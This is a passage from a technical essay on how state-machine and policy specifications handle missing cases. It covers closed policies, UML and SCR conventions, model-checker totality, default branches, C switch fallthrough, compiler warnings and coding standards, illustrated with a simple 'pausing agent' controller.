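Researchers in automated planning usually do not require a total policy. A planner starts from a known initial state and a model that lists the possible outcomes of each action. A policy is *closed* if it specifies an action for every state the agent can reach by following the policy from the initial state. It need not specify actions for other states.

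The main reason to leave these responses out is that it saves work. A system with 30 on-off switches has 2³⁰ states, or more than a billion, while a good policy for it may pass through only a few hundred. Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein's algorithm LAO* (2001) expands the states that the best policy found so far can reach, revises the policy and repeats. It can find an optimal policy for a given starting state without evaluating the remaining states. Within the model, an agent following that policy never reaches the states it omits, so entries for them would change nothing. Omitting them also spares engineers from maintaining code that no ordinary test would run.

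Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, formalize a related idea for deterministic systems. They consider an agent and its environment together and mark some of their joint states as good. For a thermostat, these might be the states with a room temperature between 19 and 25°C. A set of joint states is *forward-closed* if a system in the set at one step is still in it at the next. The agent counts as a good regulator if some non-empty, forward-closed set lies entirely within the good states. A system that starts in this set stays in good states forever, but the definition requires nothing of the agent when the system starts anywhere else.

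Under the theorem, an observer can say that an agent in a given state "believes" the environment to be in one of the states paired with that agent state in the forward-closed set. Some agent states may be paired with no environment state. Virgo and colleagues call the beliefs in these states "absurd", since nothing could make them true. They regard the states as harmless because the agent can never enter them as long as its sensor readings are possible according to its beliefs. This is the closed-policy argument in another form, and it depends entirely on the condition about sensor readings.

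The pausing agent's eight rules form a closed policy under a model that assumes the console disables resume until the agent has paused, the console disables start while the agent is paused, and faults occur only during work. None of the four gaps can occur under these assumptions. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only as reliable as the model.

A closed policy is adequate only under several assumptions:

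- The agent really begins in the initial state that the planner used.
- The model lists every outcome that can happen, including the improbable ones.
- The agent correctly identifies its current state and performs the actions that its policy specifies.
- The model still fits after someone upgrades the equipment or moves the agent elsewhere.
- Nobody bases a decision on what the agent would do in the states without entries.

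Ariane 5 violated the fourth assumption, and the machine that ignored its own defection violated the third. The transparent boxes violate the last. Improving the model's list of outcomes would not help there, because the payoff depends on the policy's entry for an observation that does not occur.

Some planning systems respond to an unlisted state by making a new plan. This can work well if the agent recognises that it has left the states it planned for, the model is still accurate enough to plan with, and there is time. A delivery robot that finds a corridor blocked can stand still while it computes another route, but an aircraft in an unfamiliar spin may not have time to replan. Replanning is also itself a response to situations that the first plan excluded, so someone still has to decide what the agent does while it is planning.

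The missing pairs are ruled out for different reasons, some weaker than others. The pausing agent's own table rules out Idle+fault after the first observation. An engineer can confirm this by reading eight rules, and only an error such as corrupted memory could produce the pair. A disabled button rules out Idle+resume at the first observation, but another team could enable it without looking at the agent's specification. Paused+fault is ruled out by assuming that equipment breaks only while it is running. This is the least plausible of the three reasons, and a wrong response to this pair, such as starting work, would be the most dangerous.

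## What happens where the specification says nothing?

The pausing agent's table leaves four pairs blank, and anyone who runs, tests or analyses the agent needs a convention for interpreting the blanks. Engineers and theorists use several conventions, which give different results. The table below applies six of them to two short runs that start in Idle. In the first run, the operator presses stop, start and resume, so the agent reaches the blank pair Paused+start. In the second, a fault occurs and then the operator presses start, so the blank pair is Idle+fault.

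| Convention for a blank | stop, start, resume | fault, start |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the input | Stays paused at start, works at resume | Ignores the fault, works at start |
| Save the input for a later state | Works at resume, then receives the saved start and keeps working | Works at start, then receives the saved fault and halts |
| Reject the run | Never works | Never works |
| Allow any response | May work as soon as start arrives | May work as soon as the fault arrives |
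| Assume the input cannot occur | No such run | No such run |
| Treat the input as an error | Reports an error at start | Reports an error at the fault |

The eight written rules are the same in every row.

### Ignored and saved inputs

Software engineers often draw state machines in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a family of standard diagrams. UML's state machines descend from David Harel's Statecharts of the 1980s. In STATEMATE, an early tool for Statecharts that Harel helped to design, an event lasts only one step, so one that triggers nothing disappears. A UML 2 state machine similarly discards an event if no transition is enabled and the current state does not defer it, according to a copy of the UML 2 text at the University of Ottawa. Altair's *Event processing*, a help page for a commercial state-chart tool, gives the same rule.

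The UML standard once allowed tools to differ on whether they discard unmatched events. In *UML 2.2 RTF*, a record of issues with the standard, OMG, which maintains UML, concluded that this was incorrect because a machine always discards an unmatched event unless it defers the event.

O'Reilly's *deferred event*, an entry from a UML reference manual, explains that a modeler can mark an event as deferrable in a certain state. If the event arrives in that state and triggers no transition, the machine saves it until reaching a state where the event is not deferrable. Deferral is therefore specified explicitly, although it adds no arrow to the diagram. In the Idle+fault case, an agent that discards the fault will later start work on broken equipment, while one that defers it will halt just after starting.

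A reader of such a diagram also has to know which dialect its author used. According to a lecture at the University of Freiburg (2012), the dialects share a common core, but some constructs have slightly different meanings in each.

### Rejected runs

In automata theory, a finite-state machine often sorts input sequences into accepted and rejected ones, and it rejects any sequence that reaches a missing transition. Pellen and colleagues give the standard way to make such a machine complete. They direct every missing transition to a new non-accepting state, the *sink*, which leads only to itself. With a sink, the pausing agent has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs: the original eight, four that lead into the sink and four that stay there.

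Completing the machine does not change which sequences it accepts, but some verification methods depend on this step. To check whether a system obeys a specification, a program can search for a behaviour that the system produces and the specification rejects. The search uses the *complement* of the specification, which accepts whatever the original rejects. The program builds the complement by swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of the completed machine.

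Suppose an analyst uses the pausing agent's table as a specification and makes all three states accepting. The specification then accepts every sequence that the rules cover and rejects "stop, start". If the analyst builds the complement by swapping accepting and non-accepting states without first adding the sink, no accepting state remains. The complement accepts nothing, so the program finds no forbidden behaviour and every system passes. If the analyst adds the sink first, it becomes the complement's only accepting state, and the complement accepts "stop, start".

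With a sink state, a single accidental press of start during a pause would permanently disable the agent, which might be acceptable for a machine tool but not for an autopilot.

### Permitted chaos

Rumpe and Klein (2014), in *Automata Describing Object Behavior*, interpret a missing transition in nearly the opposite way. It leaves both the output and the next state open, so any behaviour is acceptable, which they call "chaos". A developer *refines* an automaton by narrowing the set of behaviours it allows. One refinement rule lets the developer add a transition where none existed, which makes the automaton more robust because a definite response replaces the chaos.

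A reviewer therefore can't tell whether an edit makes a specification stricter without knowing which convention it uses for blanks. Suppose an author adds the rule "Idle+fault: wait, Paused". The specification accepts more sequences if a blank means rejection, but allows fewer behaviours if a blank means chaos, with the number of deterministic completions falling from 6,561 to 729.

Circuit designers use unspecified outputs to save hardware. They mark an output as a *don't-care* if they expect its input never to occur, and a synthesis program picks whichever value gives the smaller circuit. For example, a decimal digit stored in four bits uses only ten of the 16 possible patterns. A circuit that detects the digits 8 and 9 (1000 and 1001) normally has to check that the first bit is 1 and the next two are 0. If the designer marks the outputs for the six unused patterns as don't-cares, the circuit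 only has to check the first bit. But if electrical noise produces 1111, the smaller circuit will also indicate an 8 or a 9.

A program could shrink the pausing agent from three states to two in the same way. Stop is the only observation for which Idle and Paused both have a rule, and they respond to it identically. The program can therefore merge them by giving each state the other's remaining rule. Paused+start then becomes "work, Working", so a start signal ends a pause. The program would add this rule because it saves a state, whether or not the rule is safe.

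### Impossible inputs and errors

Sachtleben and Peleska (2021), in *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models*, distinguish *ignored* inputs from *disabled* ones, which cannot occur in a given state. Their example is a card reader for shop payments, with ten states and nine inputs. Of the 90 state-input pairs, 23 have a rule, and the input is ignored in 18 and disabled in 49. The card reader ignores a new payment request while it is handling an earlier one. A customer cannot remove a card that the reader has drawn inside, or press an "ok" button that is not on the screen. The diagram has no arrows for either ignored or disabled inputs, so Sachtleben and Peleska list them in a separate table.

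In the pausing agent, a greyed-out start button would make Paused+start a disabled input, but nobody can grey out a fault.

Under the remaining convention, the input can occur but is treated as an error, as unhandled events are in the programming language P. This exposes the gap in the specification, but someone still has to decide what the agent does after it reports the error.

### The "otherwise" rule in SCR tables

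Some formal notations assume that the system ignores any input the specification doesn't cover, which limits what a checking tool can find. The Software Cost Reduction (SCR) method grew out of a 1979 requirements document for the flight software of the A-7, a US attack aircraft. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) gives SCR's tables a formal meaning and presents a program that checks them.

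Their main example is a controller that adds coolant to a nuclear reactor when water pressure falls too low. It keeps track of a *mode*, which is SCR's word for a state. In the mode TooLow, the controller switches this "safety injection" on unless an operator has overridden it. In the modes Permitted and High, injection is off. A *mode transition table* lists the events that change the mode:

| Current mode | Event | New mode |
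|---|---|---|
| TooLow | pressure rises to Low or above | Permitted |
| Permitted | pressure rises to Permit or above | High |
| Permitted | pressure falls below Low | TooLow |
| High | pressure falls below Permit | Permitted |

Low and Permit are constants, and Permit is larger. The table has no row for events that leave the mode unchanged, such as a small rise in pressure that does not reach Low. Heitmeyer and colleagues add a final line to the formal definition, which says that the mode stays the same if none of the listed events occurs. The table therefore defines a total function, with a result for every combination of mode and event, even if it has no rows.

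The same rule applies to *event tables*, which describe how events change other variables. If someone forgets to list an event, the variable keeps its old value. If that variable controls a valve, an open valve stays open, so leaving the variable unchanged is not always the same as doing nothing.

SCR's *condition tables*, by contrast, give a variable's value under the conditions that currently hold. For example, injection is on or off depending on the mode and the override. Heitmeyer and colleagues require coverage for these tables, and their program reports any missing case. They do not require it for mode transition tables, where the "otherwise" rule already determines the result in every case.

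Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that an event may be absent from a table because it cannot occur in a given mode, or because it can occur but should not change anything. A forgotten event looks the same in the table. Suppose the controller starts in TooLow and the author forgets the row for High. The other rows do not conflict, and the controller can still reach every mode from TooLow, so the table passes the program's checks. But once the pressure has risen to Permit, the mode stays High forever, and safety injection never comes on again, even if the pressure drops to zero.

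Even with all four rows, the "otherwise" rule can produce a dangerous result. Suppose Low is 900 and Permit is 1,000, and the pressure drops from 1,050 to 850 between two readings. The row for High moves the controller to Permitted. The next reading is 840. In SCR, the event "pressure falls below Low" occurs only if the previous reading was at or above Low, so no row applies and the mode stays Permitted. Injection remains off until the pressure rises to at least 900 and then falls below it again.

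Whether this can happen depends on how quickly the pressure can change. The framework behind SCR has a place to record such physical limits, but nothing in the mode table would prompt a reader to look for one. An author who had to write a response for every pressure reading in Permitted mode would have had to consider a reading of 840.

The TCAS II specification is written in the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML). As Heitmeyer and colleagues describe it, an RSML specification is complete only if it gives an explicit response to every possible input event. If the system should stay in its current state, the author has to write a transition from that state to itself.

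In the SCR style, the pausing agent's mode transition table would need only five rows, one for each rule that changes the state. The table would omit seven pairs, three where the author decided that the agent should stay in its current state and four that are gaps, and it would not distinguish between them. In the RSML style, the author would write all eight rules, and a checker would report the four remaining pairs.

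SCR's convention saves a great deal of writing. One of the A-7's mode transition tables runs to more than 14 pages even though it lists only changes. Authors can easily remove some gaps by giving the undefined case a name. In the original A-7 document, the weapons mode was undefined when the pilot had no weapon allocated, and a later model by Faulk, another SCR researcher, added a mode called None for that case.

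### Testing against a partial machine

In conformance testing, a tester feeds inputs to an implementation and compares its outputs with those of a reference model. If the model is partial, the tester has to decide which implementations should pass. Sachtleben and Peleska compare several standards:

- Under *reduction*, the implementation may produce only the input-output sequences that the model allows. A machine that never does anything passes.
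- Under *quasi-reduction*, the implementation must accept every input that the model accepts and give an allowed output. It may respond to other inputs in any way. This suits a model that is partial because someone will specify the rest later.
- Under *strong reduction*, the implementation must accept exactly the inputs that the model accepts, and its outputs must be allowed ones. This suits hidden buttons and blocked card slots.

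Quasi-reduction is very permissive because it stops constraining the implementation after the first undefined input. Under this standard, a paused agent that receives a start signal and then ignores every stop signal still conforms to the pausing agent's table. Sachtleben and Peleska give the example of a card reader that accepts a payment authorisation before anyone has inserted a card.

Much of the theory assumes complete machines, which avoids the problem. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* makes this assumption and defines a test as an input sequence for which the specification has a rule at every step. Under this definition, no test of the pausing agent can include a start signal during a pause.

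Gaps also make it harder to tell states apart. Many methods check that an implementation has reached the right state by applying inputs that produce different responses in different states. In the pausing agent, Idle and Paused share only one defined input, stop, and in both states the agent responds by waiting and going to Paused. So no sequence of inputs defined for both states can show which one the agent was in.

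A tester who treats the blanks as disabled inputs, and can see which inputs are available, can tell Idle from Paused without applying any input, because Idle offers start and Paused offers resume. Sachtleben and Peleska measured the benefit by generating test suites for the card reader that would catch every non-conforming implementation with at most ten states. The suite had 473 test cases when the method could use the visible inputs to distinguish states, and 1,509 when it always had to apply at least one input. When the method could use only inputs defined in both states, as in testing for quasi-reduction, the computation ran out of memory.

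Testers can also complete the model first and then use a standard method, but this turns their convention into a requirement. For example, if they fill every blank with "stay in the same state", an agent that moves from Idle to Paused after a fault will fail the tests, even though this may be the safer design.

### Why model checkers require a next state

A model checker is a program that checks whether a property holds in a model by exploring the model's states. Analysts usually write the property in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". The standard definitions of these operators refer to infinite paths through the model, so they require a *total* transition relation, in which every state has at least one successor.

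Without this requirement, a state could have no successor. No infinite path would start there, so every claim about all infinite paths from it would be true because there would be no counterexample. Both "on every path the agent eventually works" and "on every path the agent never works" would hold.

A total transition relation is a much weaker condition than a complete specification. The pausing agent's transition relation is total because each state has at least two rules. A model checker given only the eight rules would never explore a fault in Idle or Paused, which amounts to assuming that such faults are impossible. It would therefore confirm that the agent never responds to a fault by working, even though the agent does so in Idle, Paused or both in 3,645 of the 6,561 completions.

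States without successors can appear when an analyst combines the agent with a model of its surroundings. Suppose the console's designer assumed that an idle agent stays idle when it receives a stop signal. The operator presses stop at the beginning, and the agent moves to Paused. The console greys out the stop button and, still set up for an idle agent, offers only start. If the model also assumes that faults occur only during work, nothing more can happen, because the agent has no rule for start in Paused. A tool that searches for states without successors will find this deadlock.

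The analyst may make the relation total by adding a *self-loop*, a transition from a state to itself, to every state that has no successor. A search for deadlocks then finds none. The path that repeats the stuck state forever looks like a long pause, and it satisfies any requirement that only forbids the agent from doing something wrong while paused.

A requirement that the agent eventually works again fails on this path. But it also fails if the operator never presses resume, so the analyst may add a fairness assumption, such as "the operator presses resume infinitely often". The stuck path violates this assumption because resume is never available at the console. The model checker therefore disregards the path, and the requirement passes.

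An analyst can prevent this by searching for deadlocks before adding any self-loops, or by adding a transition from each dead end to a new state labelled "stuck" and requiring that no run ever reaches it.

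## How do default branches and fallthrough hide missing cases?

Many authors deal with blanks by writing a *default branch*, a single rule with a keyword such as "else", "otherwise" or "default" that gives a response to every pair they have not listed. Unlike the implicit rules of SCR and UML, this rule appears in the text, so a reader can see what it does, but not which cases it covers or whether the author thought about any of them.

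### Why a default passes the coverage check

Suppose the transitions out of a state have the guards *g*₁ to *g*ₙ. An else branch adds the guard "none of *g*₁ to *g*ₙ is true". The coverage check takes the OR of all the guards:

(*g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ) ∨ ¬(*g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ)

With an else branch, the completeness formula has the form "P or not P", which is always true. The else branch can't conflict with another guard either, because its guard is false whenever another is true. The formula doesn't include the branch's action or next state, so the check gives the same result whether the branch shuts the agent down or starts it working.

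An else branch is the easiest way to get the two-requirement tautology that Jaffe and Leveson warn about. For the pausing agent's Working state, the rule "on stop, halt; otherwise, work" gives an action for every observation. It covers start and resume, as the author presumably intended, but it also makes the agent keep working during a fault. Even when an author writes an assumption into a condition, such as a legal range for an input, an else branch supplies a response to values outside the range, so nobody has to consider what those values might mean.

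An analyst can recover the list of absorbed cases by deleting the default and running the check again.

### Three defaults for the pausing agent

Suppose the pausing agent's owner requires two safety rules:

1. After a stop, the agent does no work until a resume.
2. After a fault, the agent does no work until a resume.

The eight written rules comply with both. An author might fill the four gaps with a single default, and the table shows three candidates. Each run starts in Idle.

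| Default | stop, start | fault, start | resume, start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, go to Working | Works at start, breaking rule 1 | Works at the fault, breaking rule 2 | Works at resume |
| Wait, stay in the same state | Stays paused | Works at start, breaking rule 2 | Works at start |
| Halt, go to Paused | Stays paused | Stays paused | Refuses to start |

When a fault arrives, the cautious-looking default "wait, stay in the same state" is safe in Paused because the agent stays paused. In Idle, the same default discards the fault, so the agent starts working at the next start signal.

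The default "halt, go to Paused" satisfies both safety rules but makes the agent less useful. A stray resume signal moves the idle agent to Paused, where it refuses a start signal that neither rule forbids. The operator has to press resume again to get it working.

No other single default avoids this problem. The second rule requires Idle+fault to lead to Paused, but accepting a start after a stray resume requires Idle+resume to lead to a state other than Paused. A default with a fixed next state sends both pairs to that state, and a default that keeps the current state leaves both in Idle.

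The author can count the safe completions by considering each gap in turn:

- **Idle+resume** has nine safe responses. The rules permit work once a resume arrives, and no earlier stop or fault restricts the agent after that.
- **Idle+fault** has two. The action must be wait or halt, and the next state must be Paused, because an agent in Idle or Working responds to a start signal by working.
- **Paused+start** has two for the same reason, since the agent may be in Paused because of a stop.
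- **Paused+fault** also has two.

With these choices, every stop or fault leaves the agent in Paused, and only a resume takes it out. So 9 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 of the 6,561 completions are safe, or about 1.1 percent, although all 6,561 pass the coverage check. In 48 of the 72, the agent also accepts a start after a stray resume.

Suppose a later version of the agent can also observe a low battery. Adding this observation raises the number of gaps from four to seven, as adding the one for withdrawn permission did. The coverage check would report the three new gaps if there were no default. Because there is a default, the check reports no gaps before or after the change, and the default now supplies the response for seven of the 15 pairs.

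The agent's response to a low battery then depends on a rule that someone wrote for other cases. Under "work, go to Working", a low battery sets an idle agent working. Under "wait, stay in the same state", a working agent waits once and continues working at the next start signal. "Halt, go to Paused" may be acceptable, but a resume would set the agent working again even if nobody had charged the battery. The halt rule also satisfies both safety rules after the change, so testing the agent against them would not alert anyone to the new pairs.

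### Two kinds of fallthrough

A default is a deliberate catch-all. *Fallthrough* can have a similar effect by accident, when control passes out of the intended case.

The first kind occurs in C and related languages. A C `switch` statement jumps to the label that matches a value and runs the code from there until it meets a `break`. In this fragment for the Working state, the programmer has forgotten one:

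```c
switch (observation) {
case FAULT:
case STOP:
    action = HALT;  next = PAUSED;
case START:
case RESUME:
    action = WORK;  next = WORKING;
    break;
}
```

When a stop arrives, the program sets the action to halt and then immediately overwrites it with work. Each of the four observations has a label, so a check for missing labels passes. The programmer did intend the fallthrough from `FAULT` to `STOP`, since the two share a response. Fallthrough is therefore sometimes useful, and a compiler can't simply forbid it.

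The GCC manual's *Options to Request or Suppress Warnings* describes `-Wimplicit-fallthrough`, a C compiler warning for this mistake. Programmers can silence it with an attribute or a comment where they want control to continue into the next case. At the most lenient setting that still warns, any comment in the right place silences it, so an unrelated comment can hide a missing `break`. At the strictest setting, only the attribute works. According to Red Hat's *wimplicit fallthrough in gcc 7* (2017), GCC also doesn't warn when a case falls into a default that only breaks or returns, where the missing `break` makes no difference.

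The second kind of fallthrough occurs when no condition in a list matches and control passes the end of the list. This fragment is for the Idle state:

```c
if (observation == START) {
    action = WORK;  next = WORKING;
} else if (observation == STOP) {
    action = WAIT;  next = PAUSED;
}
perform(action);
state = next;
```

If a fault arrives, neither condition is true, and the program performs whatever action the variable already holds. If the variable has no assigned value, C does not guarantee any particular result. If the programmer set `action` to `WORK` and `next` to `WORKING` at the top of the function because that is the usual case, the fault starts the agent working. The initial values act as a default branch even though the code contains neither `else` nor `default`.

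GCC can warn that a variable may lack a value on some paths, but giving the variable an initial value silences the warning. For false alarms, the manual also suggests adding a default branch containing `assert(0)`. If the programmer was wrong and the case does occur, the program then stops and exposes the error, as long as assertions are enabled.

The coding standard of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute recommends that a chain of conditions either end in an else or "mathematically cover every possibility". Its example tests whether a number *x* is greater than, less than or equal to zero. These tests cover every integer. But if *x* is a floating-point number, it may hold the special value NaN ("not a number"), which can result from dividing zero by zero. All three tests are false for NaN, so the program skips every branch and continues after the chain.

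### Rule order and the else rule

Many languages check conditions in order and apply the first rule that matches. Each rule therefore has an unwritten condition that no earlier rule matched, so moving a rule can change when it applies.

Suppose the pausing agent's author writes two broad rules. Under one, an agent in Paused waits and stays paused, whatever it observes. Under the other, an agent that observes a resume works and goes to Working, whatever its state. Both rules match Paused+resume, and the agent follows whichever is listed first. If that is the resume rule, the agent resumes normally, but if it is the Paused rule, an agent that pauses will never work again. Both orders cover the same six pairs, and taking the first match resolves the overlap, so checks of coverage and disjointness give the same results for both. A catch-all at the top of such a list prevents every later rule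 from running.

In a C `switch`, the position of the default doesn't affect which label matches, but it can affect which code runs when there is fallthrough. MISRA C, a set of coding rules for safety-related software, requires the default to come first or last so that readers can find it. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 Rule 16.5*, a help page for a checking tool, gives a compliant example in which the default comes first and falls through into the case for zero. The program therefore treats every unlisted value as zero. If a programmer used this layout in the pausing agent and zero stood for start, the agent would treat an unknown observation as a start signal.

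Decision tables also have a catch-all, called the *else rule*. Analysts use these tables for requirements that depend on several yes-or-no conditions. Each column is a rule that gives a combination of answers and the resulting action, and a dash means the answer doesn't matter. The table below is for an agent that receives a resume event while it is paused.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Else |
|---|---|---|---|
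| Has someone cleared the fault? | no | yes | |
| Is the battery above 20 percent? | – | yes | |
| Is an operator at the console? | – | – | |
| **Action** | wait | work | work |
| **Combinations covered** | 4 | 2 | 2 |

*n* conditions give 2ⁿ combinations, here eight, and a rule with *k* dashes covers 2ᵏ of them. If no two rules overlap, an analyst can check the table by adding up the number of combinations each rule covers. The two ordinary rules cover six, so two are missing. In both, someone has cleared the fault but the battery is low.

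The else rule covers whatever combinations remain, so the total is always eight, even if an editor accidentally deletes the first rule. The else rule then covers six combinations instead of two, and the agent will resume work with a fault that nobody has cleared.

### The case for defaults

A well-chosen default can still be safer than a list of cases, because even careful designers will overlook some cases. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, *fail-safe defaults*, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. They credited this principle to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. They expected the designers of any large system to give some objects too little thought, and wanted those objects to be inaccessible.

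Their argument depends on a forgotten permission being easier to discover than a forgotten prohibition. A legitimate user who is wrongly refused will complain, but normal use may never reveal an omission that could let an intruder in.

The same reasoning applies to conditions on numbers. Suppose the pausing agent reads its battery level and should work only if the level is at least 20 percent. Two programmers write:

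- If the level is between 20 and 100, work; otherwise, halt.
- If the level is below 20, halt; otherwise, work.

The two rules give the same result for every real battery level, and both are complete. If the sensor comes loose and reports 255, the first agent halts and the second works.

Jaffe and Leveson describe an Australian bank whose cash machines had an unsafe default. When the bank's central computer was overloaded, the machines paid out whether or not customers had the money in their accounts. The overload alone would only have been an annoyance, but Jaffe and Leveson say the bank lost a great deal of money because nobody had specified how the machines should respond to it.

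Fail-safe defaults are easiest to apply to access control, since a computer can nearly always refuse to open a file, but a control system may have no response that is safe in every state. The pausing agent can reasonably halt by default if its task can stop at any point. But if the task is to move money between two accounts, halting halfway could leave one account debited and the other unchanged.

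A default also helps when a variable holds a value it should never have. Programmers often name a variable's possible values in a list called an *enumeration*, but C stores each name as an ordinary number. Suppose the pausing agent stores its observation in one byte, with start as 0, stop as 1, resume as 2 and fault as 3. The byte can also hold 252 other values. If electrical interference flips one of the byte's eight bits, six of the eight possible errors produce an unlisted value, which a default can catch. The other two produce another valid observation, which a default can't catch. For example, flipping the last bit of fault (binary 11) gives resume (binary 10).

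Engineers can reduce this risk by choosing codes that differ in several bits. If the four observations are encoded as 00000000, 00001111, 11110000 and 11111111, any two codes differ in at least four bits, so an error in up to three bits always produces an unlisted value.

Some inputs also come from sets too large to list. A 32-bit sensor reading has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a person or a language model could write a practically unlimited number of messages. A program can sort such inputs into categories, but it needs a catch-all for anything that fits none of them.

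### Should every switch have a default?

Two well-known coding standards give opposite advice on default labels. MISRA C requires one in every `switch` statement. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Rule 16.4* describes this as defensive programming, since the input may be a value the programmer didn't expect, even if the cases cover every value they did. If the default needs no action, the programmer should add a comment explaining why.

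The developers of LLVM, a collection of open-source compiler tools, tell contributors not to write a default in a `switch` that already names every member of an enumeration. Their compiler can warn about a missing member, but only if there is no default. When a developer adds a member, these warnings show which `switch` statements don't yet handle it.

Omitting the default leaves open what happens when a value is corrupted. LLVM's developers put a marker called `llvm_unreachable` after the `switch` where they need one. In test builds, a program that reaches the marker prints a message and exits. In release builds, the marker lets the compiler omit code for that path, so the program's behavior is undefined if it gets there. Under the guidelines, developers should not use the marker for errors that user input can trigger. Leaving the behavior undefined is reasonable for a compiler, because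 a developer can usually run it again after a crash, but it would be a poor choice for a brake controller.

In a MISRA forum discussion of the corresponding rule for C++, *9.4.2*, the user cgpzs (2025) described the choice as a balance between two risks. The program may fail to handle a valid member of the enumeration, or it may fail to handle a number that is not a member. In the user's example, someone adds a third member to an enumeration, and a function in a distant file returns 0 for it because of an earlier default. The user asked for evidence that the second risk was more likely. MISRA replied that it had considered both risks when drafting the rule and would revisit the question, but gave no figures.

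Which risk is larger probably depends on the system. Forgotten cases matter more when developers often add members to their enumerations. Corrupted values matter more in equipment that runs for months near sources of interference, and in programs that convert unchecked numbers from outside into members of an enumeration. A compiler can find a forgotten case, but not a corrupted value, before the program runs.

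### Warnings about absorbed cases

C compilers have several warnings with easily confused names for missing cases and defaults. The table shows which ones apply to a `switch` over the pausing agent's four observations. The first three options are from GCC, and the fourth is from Clang, LLVM's C compiler.

| Contents of the switch | `-Wswitch` | `-Wswitch-enum` | `-Wswitch-default` | `-Wcovered-switch-default` |
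|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cases, no default | silent | silent | warns | silent |
| Four cases and a default | silent | silent | silent | warns |
| Three cases, no default | warns | warns | warns | silent |
| Three cases and a default | silent | warns | silent | silent |

Only `-Wswitch-enum` reports the last combination, in which a known observation has no case of its own and goes to the default branch. The more familiar `-Wswitch`, part of GCC's standard set of warnings, does not. The two options on the right enforce opposite policies, so if both are on, a `switch` that names all four cases will always trigger one of them.

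Even experienced developers may not know about these options. In April 2026 a developer of NTPsec, which synchronises computers' clocks, looked for a way to make the compiler reject a `switch` with missing cases. In *switch/default -- enum, want compiler error*, Murray (2026) reported finding `-Wswitch-enum` in the manual after another contributor suggested Clang's option.

One reason to leave `-Wswitch-enum` off is that it also warns when a programmer deliberately handles only a few cases. A function that responds to three keys on a keyboard, for example, would have to name all the others. cgpzs objects that programmers would have to add irrelevant labels or suppress the warning each time.

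OCaml, whose compiler checks that a list of patterns covers every possible value, has a similar optional warning. Suppose a type *t* has several forms, called *constructors*, and a function gives one result for form A and another for everything else, which OCaml writes as an underscore. The warning in OCaml's test output *w04.compilers.reference* describes this code as "fragile" and states that it "will remain exhaustive when constructors are added to type t". The coverage check will therefore keep passing when someone adds a constructor, so it won't prompt anyone to reconsider the function.

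The textbook *Real World OCaml* describes the coverage check as a tool for changing programs, because after a type changes, the compiler points to code that needs updating. It no longer does so wherever a catch-all absorbs the new form. The fragility warning also works when a program matches several values at once, as OCaml's *w04_failure.compilers.reference* shows with three values and a final rule of three underscores. The pausing agent's table would have the same structure in OCaml, with two values in each pattern and "_, _" as the default.

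The forum post *Fragile pattern-matching not detected* reports that OCaml's fragile-match warning does not appear for lists or optional values, and suggests that OCaml may exempt types from its standard library. This probably matters little, since nobody is likely to add a new case to either type.

Swift, Apple's programming language, lets programmers choose between two kinds of default branch. It requires every `switch` to cover all cases, but an application may depend on a library whose next version adds a case. Hacking with Swift's *handling future enum cases* distinguishes a programmer who wants to treat all the remaining cases alike from one who wants to handle each known case separately. The first can write `default`, and the second can write `@unknown default`, which runs if the program meets a case that did not exist when it was compiled.

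Nacho Soto proposed such a feature in December 2017, using the example of an enumeration with cases A, B and C and a `switch` that names only A and B. The compiler reports nothing if the `switch` has an ordinary default, but with the proposed keyword it would report that C was missing. A participant in the review discussion *SE-0192 — Non-Exhaustive Enums* argued against allowing both kinds of default in one `switch`, because the ordinary one would match new cases and the programmer would never get the warning.

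Swift only warns programmers who omit `@unknown default` where an enumeration might grow. According to *[Amendment] SE-0192*, the language's developers originally planned to make the omission an error, but reduced it to a warning so that existing code would still compile. If a programmer ignores the warning and a new case arrives, the program stops, so the gap becomes visible only after the program is in use.

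### Naming every known case and keeping a default

A programmer can guard against both forgotten cases and corrupted values by naming every known case and reserving the default for values that should not exist. For the pausing agent's Paused state, the code might be:

```c
switch (observation) {
case RESUME:
    action = WORK;  next = WORKING;
    break;
case START:      /* a start does not end a pause */
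case STOP:
case FAULT:
    action = WAIT;  next = PAUSED;
    break;
default:         /* not a known observation */
    log_unexpected(state, observation);
    action = HALT;  next = PAUSED;
    break;
}
```

With `-Wswitch-enum` on, the compiler warns here when a developer adds a low-battery observation. If the other two states have similar code, the developer gets three warnings, one for each new pair of state and observation. The default still handles a corrupted byte.

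The developers of Zabbix, a network monitoring program, use a variant of this arrangement. They turn on `-Wswitch-enum` and list the cases that need no action immediately above the default, so that those cases share its code. A new case still produces a warning. But known cases that need no action get the same response as corrupted values, so the program cannot log one without logging the other.

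Logging matters because an unexpected input often means that something else has gone wrong. Jaffe and Leveson give the example of a radar that reports a target after the system has commanded it to switch off. Either the radar is still on or its detection logic is faulty, and a default that ignores the report discards evidence of the fault. When an input is insignificant, they recommend an explicit "do nothing" requirement, which records that someone considered the case.

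The developers of Xen, a program that runs several virtual machines on one computer, argued about default labels for years before settling on a policy. In 2019 engineers from EPAM Systems, who wanted to certify Xen for safety-related use, proposed adding the default labels that MISRA C requires. Andrew Cooper, another developer, asked how "actively breaking -Wswitch", the compiler warning for missing cases, would make the code safer. Andrii Anisov suggested putting a run-time check in each default. Grall (2019), in *Add missing default labels to switch statements*, replied that the warning exists because reviewers sometimes overlook a missing case, and asked how a run-time check would help with that.

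Stabellini (2024), in *docs/misra*, added a policy on `switch` statements to Xen's coding rules. A `switch` on an enumeration needs no default, because the developers have set the compiler to reject the program if a case is missing. A `switch` on ordinary integers should have a default. If the programmer expects the named cases to cover every value, the default must treat any other value as an error, for example by stopping the affected virtual machine. If the programmer means to handle only some values, the default is empty and has a comment giving the reason. Omitting the default for enumerations gives up some protection against corrupted values, which can pass through the `switch` unnoticed.

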